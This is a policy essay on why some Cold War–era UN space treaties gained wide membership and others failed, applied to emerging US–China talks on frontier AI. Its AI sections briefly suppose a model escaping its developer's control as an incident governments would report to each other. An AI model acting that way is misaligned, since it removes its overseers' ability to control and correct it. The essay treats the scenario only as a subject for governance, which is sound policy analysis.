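# Why some space treaties negotiated by rival powers spread and others failed, and what that means for frontier AI agreements

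## The five space treaties and how many states joined each

The United Nations General Assembly adopted five treaties on outer space between 1966 and 1979 and has adopted none since. The United States and the Soviet Union dominated the early negotiations while racing each other to the Moon and building up nuclear arsenals. They acted as founding powers, the states that settle the core text of an agreement before asking others to join. Four of the treaties spread far beyond the two Cold War blocs. The fifth, the Moon Agreement, had 17 member states at the start of 2025, none of them a leading space power.

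An agreement on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) would probably have to start small, either between the United States and China or within one group of allies, and then bring in other states. Rival powers have tried something similar with space treaties several times, on related subjects and in the same forum, with very uneven results.

### How a space treaty comes to bind a state

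Governments make a multilateral treaty in stages, and a state may stop at any of them. The first stage is drafting, which for the space treaties took place in the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS) and its Legal Subcommittee. Martinez (2026), in *COPUOS at a turning point*, dates the committee to 1958, a year after the space age began.

COPUOS works by consensus, which means a text moves forward if no member formally objects, even if some members don't support it. The UN Secretariat's *Review of the Status of the Five International Legal Instruments Governing Outer Space* (1998) describes how some delegations in 1971 could not support the draft Liability Convention because its rules on compensation and settling claims fell short of what they had proposed, but let it go forward without objecting. Other delegations regretted that a claims commission's awards would not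 automatically be binding, and Canada hoped that many states would volunteer to treat them as binding. Ten states, including Canada, have done so, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Convention on International Liability for Damage caused by Space Objects*.

The same consensus rule lets a few members block a text. In the COPUOS Legal Subcommittee's *Report of the Legal Subcommittee on its sixty-fourth session* (2025), some delegations say that a draft resolution on space science and peace will not pass by consensus. A year later, Martinez reports, many states backed a UN space summit for 2027, but COPUOS again reached no consensus. The committee is also growing. It had 110 members by April 2026, according to Bond University's *Report by the Chair to the Legal Subcommittee at its 65th Session* (2026), and any of them can object. A sixth treaty looks unlikely in any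 case. That same month, the US delegation called the existing legal framework effective and saw no need for further binding agreements on the fundamental issues, according to the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*.

Once COPUOS has a treaty text, the General Assembly adopts it by resolution and opens it for signature. Adoption fixes the wording but binds no state. A state that signs shows that it intends to join, but if the treaty needs ratification, signing alone does not bind the state. To ratify, a government completes the steps its constitution requires and then deposits a formal instrument with the depositary. The depositary is the government or official that receives ratifications and keeps the list of parties, the states that the treaty legally binds.

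A state can take decades to ratify a treaty it has signed. Colombia signed the Outer Space Treaty on 27 January 1967, the day it opened. Three decades later, its government explained in a reply to the UN Secretariat that no treaty binds the country until Congress passes a law, the Constitutional Court rules on it and the government deposits its instrument of ratification. Colombia deposited that instrument in March 2024, 57 years after signing, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on principles governing the activities of States*.

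A state that never signed a treaty can join later in a single step, called accession. Latvia acceded to the Outer Space Treaty on 23 May 2025 by depositing its instrument with the United States, one of the treaty's three depositaries (US State Department, 2025). A newly independent state can also join by succession, taking over treaties that applied to its territory before independence. The Bahamas did this in 1976, with effect from its independence in 1973. A treaty usually enters into force, or becomes binding, after a set number of ratifications, which was only five for each of the five space treaties.

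### The five treaties

- The Outer Space Treaty (1967) bans nuclear weapons from orbit, forbids any state to claim territory in space, and makes states responsible for what their companies do there.
- The Rescue Agreement (1968) obliges parties to help astronauts in distress and to return them, along with any space hardware that lands on their soil.
- The Liability Convention (1972) makes a launching state pay for the damage its space objects cause, regardless of fault if the damage happens on the ground.
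- The Registration Convention (1975) obliges launching states to keep a register of what they launch and to report the entries to the UN.
- The Moon Agreement (1979) declares the Moon and its resources the common heritage of mankind, the legal idea that a resource belongs to humanity and that states may exploit it only under shared rules, with shared benefits.

The Outer Space Treaty built on a declaration of legal principles that the General Assembly had adopted in 1963, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation. The later treaties filled in parts of the Outer Space Treaty. When the chairman of COPUOS presented the Rescue Agreement to the General Assembly, he described it as "in effect, implementing article V" of the Outer Space Treaty, which covers helping astronauts.

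The party counts below come from the official tally by the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA), *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025). The dates come from the UN Secretariat's review.

| Treaty | Adopted by the General Assembly | Opened for signature | Entered into force | Parties, 1 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | 19 December 1966 | 27 January 1967 | 10 October 1967 | 116 |
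| Rescue Agreement | 19 December 1967 | 22 April 1968 | 3 December 1968 | 100 |
| Liability Convention | 29 November 1971 | 29 March 1972 | 1 September 1972 | 100 |
| Registration Convention | 12 November 1974 | 14 January 1975 | 15 September 1976 | 76 |
| Moon Agreement | 5 December 1979 | 18 December 1979 | 11 July 1984 | 17 |

UNOOSA counts a state once it has ratified, accepted, approved, acceded or succeeded. It separately marks states that have only signed, and international organisations, such as the European Space Agency, that have declared their acceptance of a treaty's rights and obligations. Since then, Latvia and Malaysia joined the Outer Space Treaty during 2025, bringing it to 118. Ecuador and Malaysia joined the Registration Convention, bringing it to 78, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on registration of objects launched into outer space*.

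The speed of ratification was an early hint of how each treaty would fare. The Liability Convention received its five ratifications in about five months, while the Moon Agreement took four and a half years to receive the same number.

### Uptake

A treaty's success depends on its uptake and its durability. Uptake is how many states join, and whether they include the states whose conduct the treaty is meant to govern. Durability is whether parties stay in the treaty and comply with it as technology and the balance of power change.

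The Outer Space Treaty has 116 parties. The Rescue Agreement and the Liability Convention each have 86% as many, the Registration Convention 66%, and the Moon Agreement 15%. These percentages are not the share of Outer Space Treaty members that joined each later treaty, because a state can join a later treaty without joining the Outer Space Treaty. Iran has been a party to the Liability Convention since 1974 but signed and never ratified the Outer Space Treaty. Costa Rica is a party to the Registration Convention but has neither signed nor joined the Outer Space Treaty.

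Space treaties mainly govern the conduct of states that launch objects into space, so it also matters which of those states have joined, and the total number of parties doesn't show that. Eleven states have established orbital launch programmes: the United States, Russia, China, India, Japan, France, Israel, Iran, North Korea, South Korea and New Zealand (through the company Rocket Lab).

| Treaty | Parties as a share of the Outer Space Treaty's | Launching states that are parties, out of 11 | Launching states outside |
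|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | 100% | 10 | Iran (signed only) |
| Rescue Agreement | 86% | 11 | None |
| Liability Convention | 86% | 11 | None |
| Registration Convention | 66% | 9 | Israel; Iran (signed only) |
| Moon Agreement | 15% | 0 | All; France and India signed only |

On this test, the Registration Convention looks much better than its 66%. It has 24 fewer parties than the Rescue Agreement, but most of the missing states launch nothing, so their absence leaves few gaps in the register. The Moon Agreement looks worse than its 15%, because no state that launches rockets into space has joined it.

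Treaty membership looks weaker, though, among states that operate satellites than among those that launch them. Many countries now own satellites that somebody else launched for them. Ebruka reports in *African States and International Space Treaties*, with data to August 2026, that of the 18 African states that operate satellites, 13 have not ratified the Registration Convention and nine are not parties to the Outer Space Treaty. A treaty can therefore cover nearly all the launchers and still miss a growing group of operators. An AI agreement could face the same problem if a few states train frontier models and many more run them, and negotiators would have to decide early which group the agreement most needs.

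Raw counts can also mislead in simpler ways. When Czechoslovakia split in 1993, one party to the Outer Space Treaty became two without anyone being persuaded to join. Twenty states that signed the treaty in 1967 had still not ratified it by May 2026, so counting signatures would make it look stronger than it is. Totals can also miss states that cooperate without joining. Croatia is not on the Dutch register's list for the Registration Convention, yet UNOOSA's *Notifications from States & Organizations* (2026) includes a submission from Croatia under a General Assembly resolution that invites states to register their launches voluntarily. COPUOS members have not all joined the treaties that the committee wrote. Secure World Foundation (2025), a non-profit that works on space sustainability, found 18 members that were not parties to the Outer Space Treaty.

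The Moon Agreement is the youngest of the five treaties, but its age does not explain its low membership. The Liability Convention had 62 ratifications when the General Assembly reviewed it ten years after its entry into force, while the Moon Agreement had nine by early 1998, more than 18 years after it opened for signature. In 1998, the Rescue Agreement had 89% as many members as the Outer Space Treaty, the Liability Convention 82% and the Moon Agreement 10%. These percentages were similar in 2025.

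### Durability

The Dutch register lists no state as having renounced the Outer Space Treaty, the Liability Convention or the Registration Convention. Parties have stayed through the end of the Soviet Union, China's arrival as a space power and the rise of private launch companies, and states were still joining in 2025.

Staying in a treaty is the weaker half of the test, however, because a state can remain a party while making a claim the treaty forbids. Colombia ratified the Outer Space Treaty with a declaration that a segment of the geostationary orbit, the high orbit where satellites keep pace with the Earth's rotation, is part of Colombia. The treaty's second article forbids such claims, yet Colombia counts as a party like any other state. At least ten parties have lodged objections, including the United States and Russia, which did so within five weeks of each other in the spring of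 2025, when they agreed on very little else. That is decent evidence of durability, since rival powers were still defending a rule they had written together nearly sixty years earlier. But it covers only one rule and one fairly weak challenger, and a launching state that broke the treaty would be a much harder case.

### What five cases can support

Five treaties are far too few for statistical analysis. They also differ in many ways, including subject, decade, the burden of complying, the number of states negotiating, and whether money was at stake. With more differences than treaties, almost any theory of why treaties spread will fit the number of states that joined each.

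Membership totals are hard to interpret because states watch each other. Argentina told the UN Secretariat in 1998 that it had so far found no substantive drawbacks in its study of the Moon Agreement. It was holding back partly because so few others had joined, and it suspected that the low total was deterring many other states. If so, low membership partly sustains itself, and a hundred governments staying out may reflect far fewer than a hundred independent judgements.

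Any comparison of the treaties has to rest on documented causes: what negotiators changed in a text and why, what reasons governments gave, and whether their behaviour matched. Even this evidence is patchy. When the UN asked all its members in 1997 what was keeping them from ratifying, only nine members of COPUOS had replied by February 1998, along with Germany on behalf of a group of mostly European states. Canada said it had not signed the Moon Agreement because its space programme planned no relevant activities in the near future. That may well have been true, but governments also give such reasons when they would rather not discuss their objections, so the drafting record is often a better guide.

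## What a frontier AI agreement would cover and where US–China talks stand

The record for a frontier AI agreement consists of a few official statements that Washington and Beijing issued separately in September and November 2026. It is much shorter than the negotiating record for each of the space treaties. Neither government has announced a treaty text, so other states have nothing to sign or accede to.

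In an agreement on frontier AI, governments could promise to warn each other when a model causes serious harm or escapes its developer's control. They could also make developers test models before release, or keep humans in charge of weapons. More ambitiously, they could limit how much computing power anyone may use to train a model, or control who gets the specialised chips that training requires. The US–China talks have touched on warnings, testing and weapons, but the two governments are in open dispute over chips.

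### The September statements

The issue of AI reached Trump and Xi Jinping through trade talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two countries discussed AI during the economic and trade consultations before Xi's state visit to Washington. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on setting up a channel for AI incidents. Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls this the two countries' first AI dialogue, but officials had already met on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under the Biden administration.

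The White House published its account of the summit late on 25 September, and China's State Council published its own the next day. The two accounts' AI passages, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
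| Its status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed to establish it |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

The sentences match so closely that officials probably agreed on a common text and each side then inserted its own name for the technology. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI of any kind. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Beijing kept writing "AI".

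The difference is harmless in a press statement, but it would matter in a treaty because the definition decides which systems the duties cover. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" much more narrowly, to mean an AI that far outperforms humans at almost everything. If the incident channel used that definition, it might not cover an accident involving an ordinary commercial model.

Both statements leave a bigger gap. Berkowitz points out that it isn't clear what kind of incident would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Nearly two months later, public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would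 meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, referred the reporter to the responsible department, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*.

Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports, citing the Chinese foreign ministry, that the two governments also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw these working-level arrangements as an attempt to make the relationship's stability more durable. That may be right, but in treaty law the September statements amount to a declaration of intent, so either government could let the channel lapse without breaking a treaty.

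### The Shenzhen meeting

American officials described the state of the talks differently before the next summit. On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters that the conversations had taken place at a technical level and that "we don't have anything to announce on it" (Prokerala, *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*, 2026). The two accounts are compatible because Bessent was describing what he hoped for, but Rubio's is the better guide to where the talks stood.

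Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reprints the readout by China's state news agency. According to the readout, Xi called on both countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", and Trump called for stronger cooperation in "farm products, energy and super intelligence". The readout records an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but no agreement on AI.

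The American account went further. The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the pledge both as covering "any military decisions" that AI makes and as meaning that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human. A drone that chooses its own target in a skirmish would break the wider version but might well comply with the narrower one.

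The Chinese readout matches neither version, since Xi's remark about human control concerned AI in general. The evidence for the pledge is therefore one official's description of a private conversation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, as of 28 November, neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

The evidence for a broader deal is even weaker. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed to "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The official Chinese readout contains no such commitment, and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism. The phrase may be a loose label for the military pledge. Negotiators should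 not count the guardrails as agreed until either government confirms them.

It is also uncertain whether the November dialogue took place. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece by Gilad Abiri in Caixin, still carried a caption on 24 November describing the next round as set for that month. Trump and Xi should meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which gives officials a new deadline for any result.

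Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power. Bessent told CNBC that the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, remained the most advanced China could buy under licence, and that few orders were coming in because China was building its own supply. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, quotes the consultant George Chen, who thought the two sides might start with something easier, such as farm trade, to build trust.

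For an agreement that other countries are meant to join, the more serious disagreement is over the role of those countries. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that the Chinese spokesperson Guo Jiakun was asked on 28 September whether the bilateral dialogue would be enough to govern AI globally. He answered that China wants the United Nations to be the main channel, alongside talks with Washington. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed any global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he acknowledged that the technology has harmful elements that need careful management. Despite their many disagreements in the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union were both willing to put their space rules before a UN committee, but Washington and Beijing have no such understanding about AI.

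### Three proposals

This situation could lead to three kinds of agreement, which differ greatly in ambition. The first would turn the present channel into duties to report and to share testing methods. The second would stop the race to superintelligence by treaty. The third would begin with partners who control the supply of chips and leave China out at first.

| | Notification and testing agreement | Treaty against premature superintelligence | Secure Chips Agreement |
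|---|---|---|---|
| Who negotiates | The United States and China | A coalition led by the United States and China | One bloc, later opened to others |
| What parties restrict | Nothing they build; they give up the freedom to stay silent about serious incidents | Large training runs, unmonitored chip clusters and some research | Who may obtain advanced chips, and on what terms |
| What outsiders are asked | Nothing yet; in an open version, to report their own incidents | To accept the same limits and inspections | To accept the bloc's rules on chips |
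| What outsiders are offered | Nothing yet; in an open version, warnings and testing methods | Chips, which non-parties cannot get | Access to advanced chips |

### An agreement to report incidents and share tests

The two governments have already sketched parts of this agreement. Bessent has outlined the exchange of testing methods and the direct alert channel. The fullest description of what Beijing might want comes from Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, in a piece 华尔街见闻 published as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. Someone involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side told the account that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to move on to specifics in November.

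The commentary says the two sides would first have to agree on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. They would then need rules for alerts, covering which events a government must report, how quickly, what information it must share, and what follows if it fails to report. The commentary argues that the rules should be binding because without notifications nobody can build up a record of cases, and without cases nobody can learn how the risks are changing. It also calls for more countries to have a voice.

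The American and Chinese lists both include an incident channel but differ on what should accompany it. Bessent speaks of exchanging best practices, which would commit neither side to anything, while Yuyuan Tantian wants consequences for a side that stays silent. A workable agreement would leave training unrestricted and would probably include a shared severity scale, a deadline for reporting anything above a certain level, a short list of facts required in each report, and regular meetings where technical staff compare how they test models before release.

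The most similar space treaty is the Registration Convention, which also requires reports without restricting the activity itself. Reporting an AI incident is more awkward than reporting a launch, which is hard to hide and not embarrassing. A government reporting that a model has escaped its developer's control would reveal a failure to its rival, and possibly how capable the model is. Governments would also depend on companies for this information, so each side would need domestic rules before it could keep its promise to the other.

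In Caixin, Abiri suggests going further and discussing what developers must do before they release a system. That would bring the agreement closer to regulation, which Trump has resisted. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that cooperation might move slowly at the federal level and that California could go first. California could write its own rules and exchange information, but it couldn't bind the United States, because the US Constitution bars states from making treaties.

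The US and China currently ask nothing of other countries and offer them nothing. An agreement that any state could join would be more useful to compare with the space treaties. New parties would accept the same reporting duty and in return receive testing methods they might not be able to develop themselves, as well as warnings about dangerous models. A country that runs frontier models but doesn't train them could gain quite a lot this way, since it would have little to report.

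### A treaty against the premature creation of superintelligence

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, published a complete draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They use "superintelligence" in the narrow sense and think building it too early could lead to human extinction. Under their plan, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence until developers knew how to proceed safely. People would keep using existing AI.

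The main restriction applies to compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Parties would ban any training run above 10^24 operations and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about twenty times the proposed ceiling. Companies could therefore keep running their existing models but couldn't train better ones by the usual method of adding compute.

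Because the founding powers would not trust each other, the draft pairs these limits with inspections. Parties would track advanced chips and bring any cluster more powerful than about 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into monitored facilities. They would also ban research that makes superintelligence easier to reach or the limits harder to check, since a better algorithm could get the same result with less compute. How well inspectors could verify compliance is a separate question.

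Other countries that joined would have the same obligations as the two founding powers. Their main reason to join would be access to chips, which members could obtain under inspection but would not supply to non-members. Most countries would give up little, since they have no companies training models anywhere near the ceiling, but they would also accept a limit on what they could ever build. The founding powers would give up far more, contrary to the usual complaint that great powers write rules for other people.

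The researchers concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, and the 2026 talks support that view. Trump and Xi have agreed to discuss risks, but neither has proposed to stop training larger models. The proposal is still worth testing because it is the most demanding of the three and sets out in treaty language what a hard limit would involve.

### A Secure Chips Agreement that starts with one bloc

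A July 2025 paper proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). A group of allies or partners would conclude the agreement first and open it to others later, possibly including rivals. Because only a few places can make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them, the likely founders are the United States and its supply-chain partners, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Taiwan's status would make its formal membership difficult, however.

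Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections of their nuclear material. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament. A similar agreement on chips would supply advanced hardware to states that agreed to keep it secure, account for it, and not pass it to states outside the agreement. Those outside would have to make their own chips or go without.

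Washington already restricts chip exports on its own authority, so this proposal would need less new machinery than the superintelligence treaty. An agreement would replace a policy that one government can change overnight with terms that buyers could rely on, which could be worth a lot to states with no chip industry. China is a much harder case. By Bessent's account, China is buying few of the chips it is allowed to buy while it develops replacements, and a promise of supply loses value as those replacements improve.

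The NPT is also an awkward model for a bloc-first agreement because two rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union, drafted much of it together and put forward identical texts in 1967. The Secure Chips Agreement would borrow the NPT's exchange of restraint for access, but one bloc would set the terms before its main rival had any say.

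## Deciding who negotiates first and when other states come in

Founding powers have to decide who writes the first text of an agreement and how late other states can change it. For the Outer Space Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each wrote a full draft and took it to a UN committee of 28 states, which worked on the drafts from July to December 1966. In 1963, the two powers and Britain had negotiated a ban on most nuclear tests among themselves and then invited every other state to sign. Both treaties gained more than a hundred parties, but France and China never joined the test ban and tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere after it was signed.

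### The resolutions that came first

Much of the Outer Space Treaty was already written down in three resolutions on space that the UN General Assembly adopted between 1961 and 1963, before talks on a treaty began. Such resolutions don't bind states as a treaty does, so governments could accept a principle without first settling how to enforce it. *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty* (Dembling and Arons, 1967) traces the treaty's clauses from these resolutions through the negotiations. Dembling and Arons were both NASA lawyers, so they lean towards the American view of the disputes, though they report the other delegations' arguments at length.

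Resolution 1721, of December 1961, began as a US proposal. It stated that international law applies in space, and that every state may explore space and celestial bodies such as the Moon but none may claim them. According to *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of American space diplomacy, the resolution also encouraged states to report their launches to the UN Secretary-General.

The two powers did much of the work on Resolution 1884 in private. President Kennedy said on 20 September 1963 that the United States intended to keep weapons of mass destruction out of orbit, according to a document from the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), the US spy-satellite agency. On 8 October, senior American officials discussed an arrangement with Moscow to do so. The State Department's *October 1963* lists the discussion among that month's arms control records. Later in October, the Assembly turned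 the understanding between the two governments into a call for all states to refrain from putting such weapons in orbit.

In December 1963 the Assembly unanimously adopted Resolution 1962, a declaration of nine legal principles. It repeated the rules of 1961 and added that states are liable for damage their spacecraft cause, keep jurisdiction over those craft in space, and must help one another's astronauts in distress. Dembling and Arons regarded the declaration as evidence of customary international law, the rules that states follow out of a sense of legal duty even without a treaty.

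According to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the Seventy-Third Meeting* (1966), Platon Morozov, who led the Soviet delegation, said that Moscow had proposed rules for space activity in 1962 and had then asked to turn the declaration into binding law. He said drafting could have begun in 1963 if Washington had not resisted. Morozov was disputing an American claim to have started the process, so he had a motive to exaggerate. But his account has some support from the American side. *The Province of All Mankind* quotes NASA's counsel warning Congress in 1959 that a comprehensive settlement of space law would be imprudent, because eminent lawyers kept revising their own recommendations.

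The prospect of a Moon landing changed American minds. In December 1965 Arthur Goldberg, the US ambassador to the UN, warned the General Assembly that the world would need a treaty on the Moon within a few years. Within six weeks a Soviet probe made the first soft landing there. State Department officials worried that astronauts might reach the Moon before a ban on territorial claims became binding.

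### Two drafts in six weeks

On 7 May 1966, President Lyndon Johnson proposed a treaty to keep the Moon free for exploration and closed to sovereignty claims. He also wanted it to provide for freedom of research, protection against contamination and help for astronauts, and to ban weapons of mass destruction, weapons tests and military manoeuvres. In *Statement by the President on the Need for a Treaty Governing Exploration*, Johnson (1966) asked Goldberg to seek early discussions in the appropriate UN body. Johnson went to COPUOS and left the Soviet Union to respond there, rather than opening a private channel to Moscow first.

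Moscow responded quickly and tried to move the talks to the UN General Assembly's autumn session. On 30 May the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, asked the UN to put a treaty on that session's agenda and listed four principles much like Johnson's. Both governments submitted complete drafts on 16 June, and the next day Soviet diplomats stopped asking to wait until autumn. Washington then chose the date for the talks, 12 July, and Moscow chose the place, Geneva.

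Goldberg later recalled that the delegations were in 80 percent agreement when talks began. *The Province of All Mankind* says this was largely because both governments had copied provisions, sometimes word for word, from the UN resolutions and the 1959 Antarctic Treaty, which had suspended territorial disputes in Antarctica and banned military activity there.

By 4 August, when the Geneva session ended, the Legal Subcommittee had agreed on nine articles. The United Nations' *Summary Record of the Seventy-First Meeting* (1966) shows India's delegate, Krishna Rao, matching each article to a passage in the two 1963 resolutions. Australia's Kenneth Bailey pointed to some new material, such as a duty to report dangers to astronauts. But in more than three weeks, the negotiators had mostly made existing principles binding and had not settled the questions the resolutions left open.

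Two of these questions were how freely states could inspect each other's stations on the Moon and whether they had to report what they did there. The United States made concessions on both when the subcommittee met again in New York on 12 September. It dropped its demand for access "at all times" and accepted a duty to report only as far as was feasible. The Press, a New Zealand newspaper, reported in *Russian Demand On Space Shots* (1966) that diplomats had regarded access as the main obstacle to a treaty. Morozov responded to the concessions by declaring that the key issue was instead the ground stations that track spacecraft.

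### The tracking-station dispute

A ground station can follow a satellite only while it is above the horizon, so a space power needs stations in many countries. By Morozov's count, the United States had agreements with 23 countries that let it track its spacecraft. Dembling and Arons concluded that the Soviet Union wanted to use the treaty to catch up.

The Soviet draft required parties to "accord equal conditions" to states engaged in exploring space. Morozov explained that if State A let State B build a tracking station on its territory, it would have to offer a similar opportunity to State C, which was pursuing the same peaceful aims. State A could still refuse both. In trade law this is a most-favoured-nation clause, under which a country that grants a benefit to one partner must grant it to all.

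Twelve other delegations joined the United States in opposing the clause. Five came from its NATO allies (Britain, France, Italy, Belgium and Canada) and two from neutral Sweden and Austria. The other five were Japan, Australia, Brazil, Mexico and Lebanon. Hungary and Bulgaria defended the clause in New York, as Mongolia had in Geneva. The objections mostly concerned the position of the host countries:

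- The British delegate said the duty would fall on certain countries because of where they were on the map, while the states launching satellites would owe nothing comparable in return.
- Mexico's delegate said he could not take a position until he knew what the space powers would accept in exchange.
- Goldberg argued that the clause rewarded states for refusing to cooperate. A country that used its tracking stations only for its own programme would owe nothing to anyone, yet could demand access wherever others had been generous.
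- Italy's delegate wanted to protect the freedom of states that had not taken part in the drafting and would meet the clause only when they considered joining.

In Geneva, Bailey warned that such a vague obligation would probably deter states from joining the treaty or from hosting stations at all. Goldberg repeated the point in New York, saying the clause would discourage states from joining a treaty whose other provisions mattered far more.

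The Soviet argument was stronger than the vote count suggests. Morozov complained that the Americans wanted his country to hand over information it had gathered at great expense, while other parties could take it for free and still refuse the Soviet Union a tracking station. Leaving everything to bilateral deals would favour the power with more friendly governments. The main objectors, Brazil, Mexico, Japan and Australia, all had tracking agreements with the United States, so in defending their freedom to choose they were also defending the American lead.

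The Soviet delegation and its supporters then refused to formally adopt any more articles until the subcommittee settled the tracking clause, and the New York session closed on 16 September without a treaty.

On 22 September US Secretary of State Dean Rusk told Gromyko that the United States would gladly open its own territory to Soviet tracking stations but could not compel other countries to do the same. He warned that if Moscow insisted, the two powers might be "the only two countries signing the outer space agreement". Goldberg offered wording under which parties would merely consider requests for stations. Gromyko replied that this settled nothing and that the Americans should show more imagination.

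On 4 October, Moscow accepted two American compromises and offered softer wording of its own on tracking, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for President Johnson* (1966). Accounts of the reason differ. *The Province of All Mankind* says the Soviets saw that their position was politically untenable and also recoiled from the idea of American stations on Soviet soil. The second reason fits poorly with Morozov's reading of the clause, under which a state that hosted no foreign stations had no obligation to host any. The president's adviser Walt Rostow reported at the time that Goldberg believed the Soviets wanted a good atmosphere for Gromyko's meeting with Johnson on 10 October (*Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson*).

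Opposition from a dozen governments probably made the clause impossible to keep, and the approaching meeting probably decided when Moscow gave it up, though the surviving documents don't show how much each counted. Countries already hosting American stations took part in the further talks that produced the final wording. Article X keeps the Soviet Union's word "equality" in asking parties to consider requests for tracking facilities on that basis, but a station still needs the host's agreement.

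### What other states changed, and what they could not

Tracking was the most dramatic case, but other delegations changed the two drafts in several places before the text was final. They also tried and failed to make changes in several places, and comparing the results shows how much influence they had.

| What other states wanted | Who pressed for it | Where the founding powers stood | Result |
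|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for all of outer space, not only the Moon and other celestial bodies | India, Austria, Japan, France and Mexico, among others | The Soviet draft already had this; the US draft did not | Adopted |
| The promise to benefit all countries in the binding text | Brazil, India, the United Arab Republic (Egypt) and others | The Soviet draft had it in the preamble | Adopted in Article I |
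| No duty on hosts to offer equal tracking rights | Twelve delegations | The US agreed; the Soviet Union did not | Adopted |
| Safety precautions for visits to lunar stations | Japan and Italy | The US wanted free access; the Soviet Union wanted prior agreement | Adopted in a US compromise |
| Advance notice of risky experiments through the UN Secretary-General | Japan | The Soviet Union refused | Dropped |
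| Care for the natural resources and environment of celestial bodies | Japan | The space powers did not accept it, by Japan's account | Dropped |
| Peaceful use only, throughout outer space | India, Brazil, Austria, Iran and Japan, among others | Both limited this rule to celestial bodies | Not adopted |

Other states succeeded in changing the text when one founding power already shared their view, or when they offered wording between the two powers' positions. They failed when both powers preferred the existing text, and a firm refusal from one power could be enough to block a change. Japan first proposed that states report risky experiments to the Secretary-General, then offered a version that made this optional. The Soviet delegation rejected both.

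Brazil and other developing countries strengthened the treaty's benefit clause by insisting that it move from the preamble to the operative text. The Soviet draft had promised in its preamble that space activities would benefit all peoples "irrespective of their degree of economic or scientific development", but a preamble generally creates no duties by itself. The phrase is now in Article I. The Brazilian delegate, Carvalho Silos, explained his concern by pointing to atomic energy, whose risks every nation shared but whose benefits reached very few. He also said that the phrase alone was not enough, and asked that the space powers be required to share information.

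This concession committed the founding powers to little. Senators J. William Fulbright and Albert Gore asked whether Article I would oblige the United States to make its communications satellites available to everyone. Goldberg told them it stated general goals and that any sharing would need separate agreements. The Senate committee then recorded its understanding that the United States would still decide how to share the results of its space programme. The United States could accept Brazil's amendment because it left so much to later interpretation, which also limited what Brazil had won.

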